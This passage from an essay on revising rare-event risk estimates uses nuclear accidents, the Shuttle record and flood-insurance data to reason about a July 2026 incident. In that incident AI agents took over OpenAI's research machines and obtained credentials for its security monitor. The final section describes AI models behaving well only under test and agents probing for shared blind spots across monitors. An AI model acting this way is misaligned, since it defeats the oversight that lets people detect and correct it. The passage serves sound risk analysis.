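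Historical counts are also easy to misuse after a disaster. Two months after Fukushima, a French engineer and an economist divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and 30 years, and got 1.2. They called another accident in Europe a statistical certainty, but an expected count of 1.2 accidents implies about a 71% probability of at least one. They had also counted the three Fukushima reactors separately, although the same tsunami struck all three. Counting them as one accident lowers the probability to about 46%.

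### How one more accident changes a rate

Statisticians often use a gamma–Poisson model to revise the rate of a rare event. It assumes that accidents occur at random at some unknown average rate. The forecaster expresses their initial belief as if they had already seen *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years. After *y* real accidents in *E* reactor-years,

new estimate of the rate = (a + y) / (b + E)

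An initial belief equivalent to one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, combined with a record of nine accidents in 14,600, gives an estimate of 10/24,600, or 40.7 per 100,000 reactor-years. If 400 reactors run the next year and one melts down, the estimate rises by 8% to 11/25,000, or 44 per 100,000. A year without an accident would have lowered it to 40. Because the record is so long, even a disaster as large as Fukushima hardly changes the estimate.

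A short record gives a very different result. Suppose two forecasters both expect one major break-in by AI agents every ten years, but one treats that belief as worth 50 years of experience and the other as worth only five. Then a year passes with one break-in:

| Weight of the initial belief | Rate before | Rate after one break-in | Rate after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years (a = 5, b = 50) | 0.10 a year | 0.12 a year | 0.098 a year |
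| 5 years (a = 0.5, b = 5) | 0.10 a year | 0.25 a year | 0.083 a year |

A large revision was reasonable because nobody in July 2026 had close to 50 years of experience with AI agents. But the revised number is the rate of break-ins, not takeovers. If each break-in had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into a takeover, the second forecaster's estimate of takeover by this route would rise from 0.01% to 0.025% a year.

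The result also depends on whether old experience still counts. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque ran the nuclear record, with Fukushima as a single accident, through four models:

| Assumption | Core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, before Fukushima | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate never changes | 62 | 67 | up 8% |
| The same, with an initial belief from plant models | 41 | 44 | up 8% |
| Safety changes at a steady rate | 1.0 | 3.2 | about 3 times higher |
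| Recent years count for more than old ones | 4.4 | 195 | about 44 times higher |

The last model discounts past experience by almost a fifth each year. A meltdown in 1989 therefore counted for only about 1% as much as one in 2011, so earlier meltdowns had little effect on the model's estimate just before Fukushima. The paper's abstract gives the increase as a factor of ten, but the estimates in the paper imply a factor of 44.

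Escobar Rangel and Lévêque defend a large increase by arguing that Fukushima exposed faults that other countries probably share. The plant's operator and regulator had both ignored evidence about tsunamis, and similar plants may be in other dangerous places with weak regulators. That is a good reason for a sizeable revision, but not specifically for a 44-fold rise. Experts who agreed on every fact about the accident could defend any rise from 8% to 44-fold.

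### The Space Shuttle

Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, risk estimates within NASA differed by a factor of 1,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

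The 24 successful shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster gave almost no evidence about whether the engineers' estimate of the risk per flight (1 in 100) or the managers' (1 in 100,000) was right. The chance of 24 successes was 79% on the engineers' figure and almost 100% on the managers', which favours the managers' figure by a ratio of only 1.3. The loss on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' figure. Someone who considered only these two figures, and was 99% sure of the managers' before the first flight, should have been 89% sure of the engineers' after the loss.

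Earlier flights had provided better evidence before the accident, when hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Officials noted that the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. Knowing how close a system came to failure is useful only if people understand what determines how close it will come next time. The same objection applies to calling the July attack halfway to a takeover, whether as a warning or as reassurance.

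NASA later used 30 years of flight experience and a full fault model to reconstruct the risk at important points in the shuttle programme (Hamlin, 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, quotes the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. Even the engineers had been too optimistic. If the risk was 1 in 12 on each of the first 24 flights, there was a 12% chance that all of them would return safely, so either NASA was lucky or the reconstruction somewhat overstates the risk.

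Hamlin found that the risk to the shuttle barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody was fixing its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%. A new method of applying insulating foam later raised it by about 80%, and changes after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003 lowered it by about 35%.

An accident can therefore reduce future risk while giving people good reason to raise their estimates of it. Someone who had put the risk at 1 in 1,000, and learned from *Challenger* that it had been 1 in 10, should have put the risk after the redesign at about 1 in 17. That is much higher than their original estimate, but lower than the risk the crew had faced. Forecasters revising their estimates after July likewise have to work out how dangerous OpenAI's practices had been and then how much its repairs changed that danger.

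NASA had made such calculations during the Apollo programme but stopped. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) describes an analysis that put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's head feared that such numbers would do "irreparable harm" and ended numerical risk assessment. Apollo's later success seemed to show that the numbers were unnecessary. If a company publishes no estimate of a risk, outsiders can't assume that its staff think the risk is low.

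### How long an update lasts

Few studies follow people long enough to see whether they keep a revised belief. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013; final version 2014) does so by tracking American households' purchases of flood insurance. Households choose each year whether to buy it, and a flood barely changes the price, so changes in purchases should partly reflect changes in how likely people think another flood is.

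In communities hit by a flood, flood insurance policies per person rose 8% in the year of the flood and peaked the next year at 9% above their earlier level. They then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. A second flood in the same community was followed by another rise and decline.

Most of these places had decades of flood records, so one more flood added very little information about the risk. Gallagher found that insurance purchases fit a model in which householders forget old floods or never learned of them, but not one in which they use the full record. New residents may explain part of the decline, since purchases fell back faster in growing communities.

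Television coverage also raised purchases of flood insurance. In communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. The size of the rise did not depend on distance from the flood or on whether the two places had similar flood histories. The American Economic Association (2016) comments that this looks more like a response to attention than a careful revision of risk estimates.

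The study looked at householders deciding whether to buy flood insurance, and experts who write down probabilities and their reasons may forget less. A purchase is also an imperfect measure of belief, because someone may buy a policy out of anxiety without thinking a flood more likely. But the study gives a reason to survey AI experts in the months after July 2026 and again several years later. If their estimates drift back down, researchers should ask what has changed, because better safeguards would justify a decline but the passage of time alone would not.

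It is sometimes correct to give older events less weight. Gallagher assumes that flood risk stayed constant, which makes ignoring old floods a mistake. The nuclear model whose risk estimate rose 44-fold is designed to discount older events, because reactors and their operators change. After an accident, its estimate would fall by about a fifth in each year without another one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

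AI systems change much faster than reactors. A nuclear plant runs for decades with many of the same parts, so a pump's record remains relevant. Developers release new AI models every few months, with different abilities and training. OpenAI withdrew the main model behind the July attack within two weeks, and the agents that took over OpenAI's research machines on 19 July already ran on a different one. If analysts discount old experience heavily enough to allow for this, they have very little data left, but without that discount their estimates describe systems that nobody uses any more.

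The other difference is that AI agents may act strategically. A worn valve is no less likely to fail when someone is inspecting it, but an AI model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Failure rates measured in tests would then be too low, and running more tests would not correct them.

Strategic agents can also make barriers fail together. If two monitoring systems each miss 1% of attacks independently, 1 attack in 10,000 will get past both. Agents that search for a shared blind spot could do so far more often. Reactors have shared weaknesses too, but the Browns Ferry fire, which disabled every emergency cooling system on one reactor, exposed them by accident. On 19 July agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which might have let them disable one barrier before trying the next.

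The NRC's precursor programme leaves out security-related reports, so it is a model for grading equipment failures and honest mistakes, not attacks by an intelligent opponent. It suits the July incident better than it might suit a later one, because the July agents made almost no effort to hide from people.
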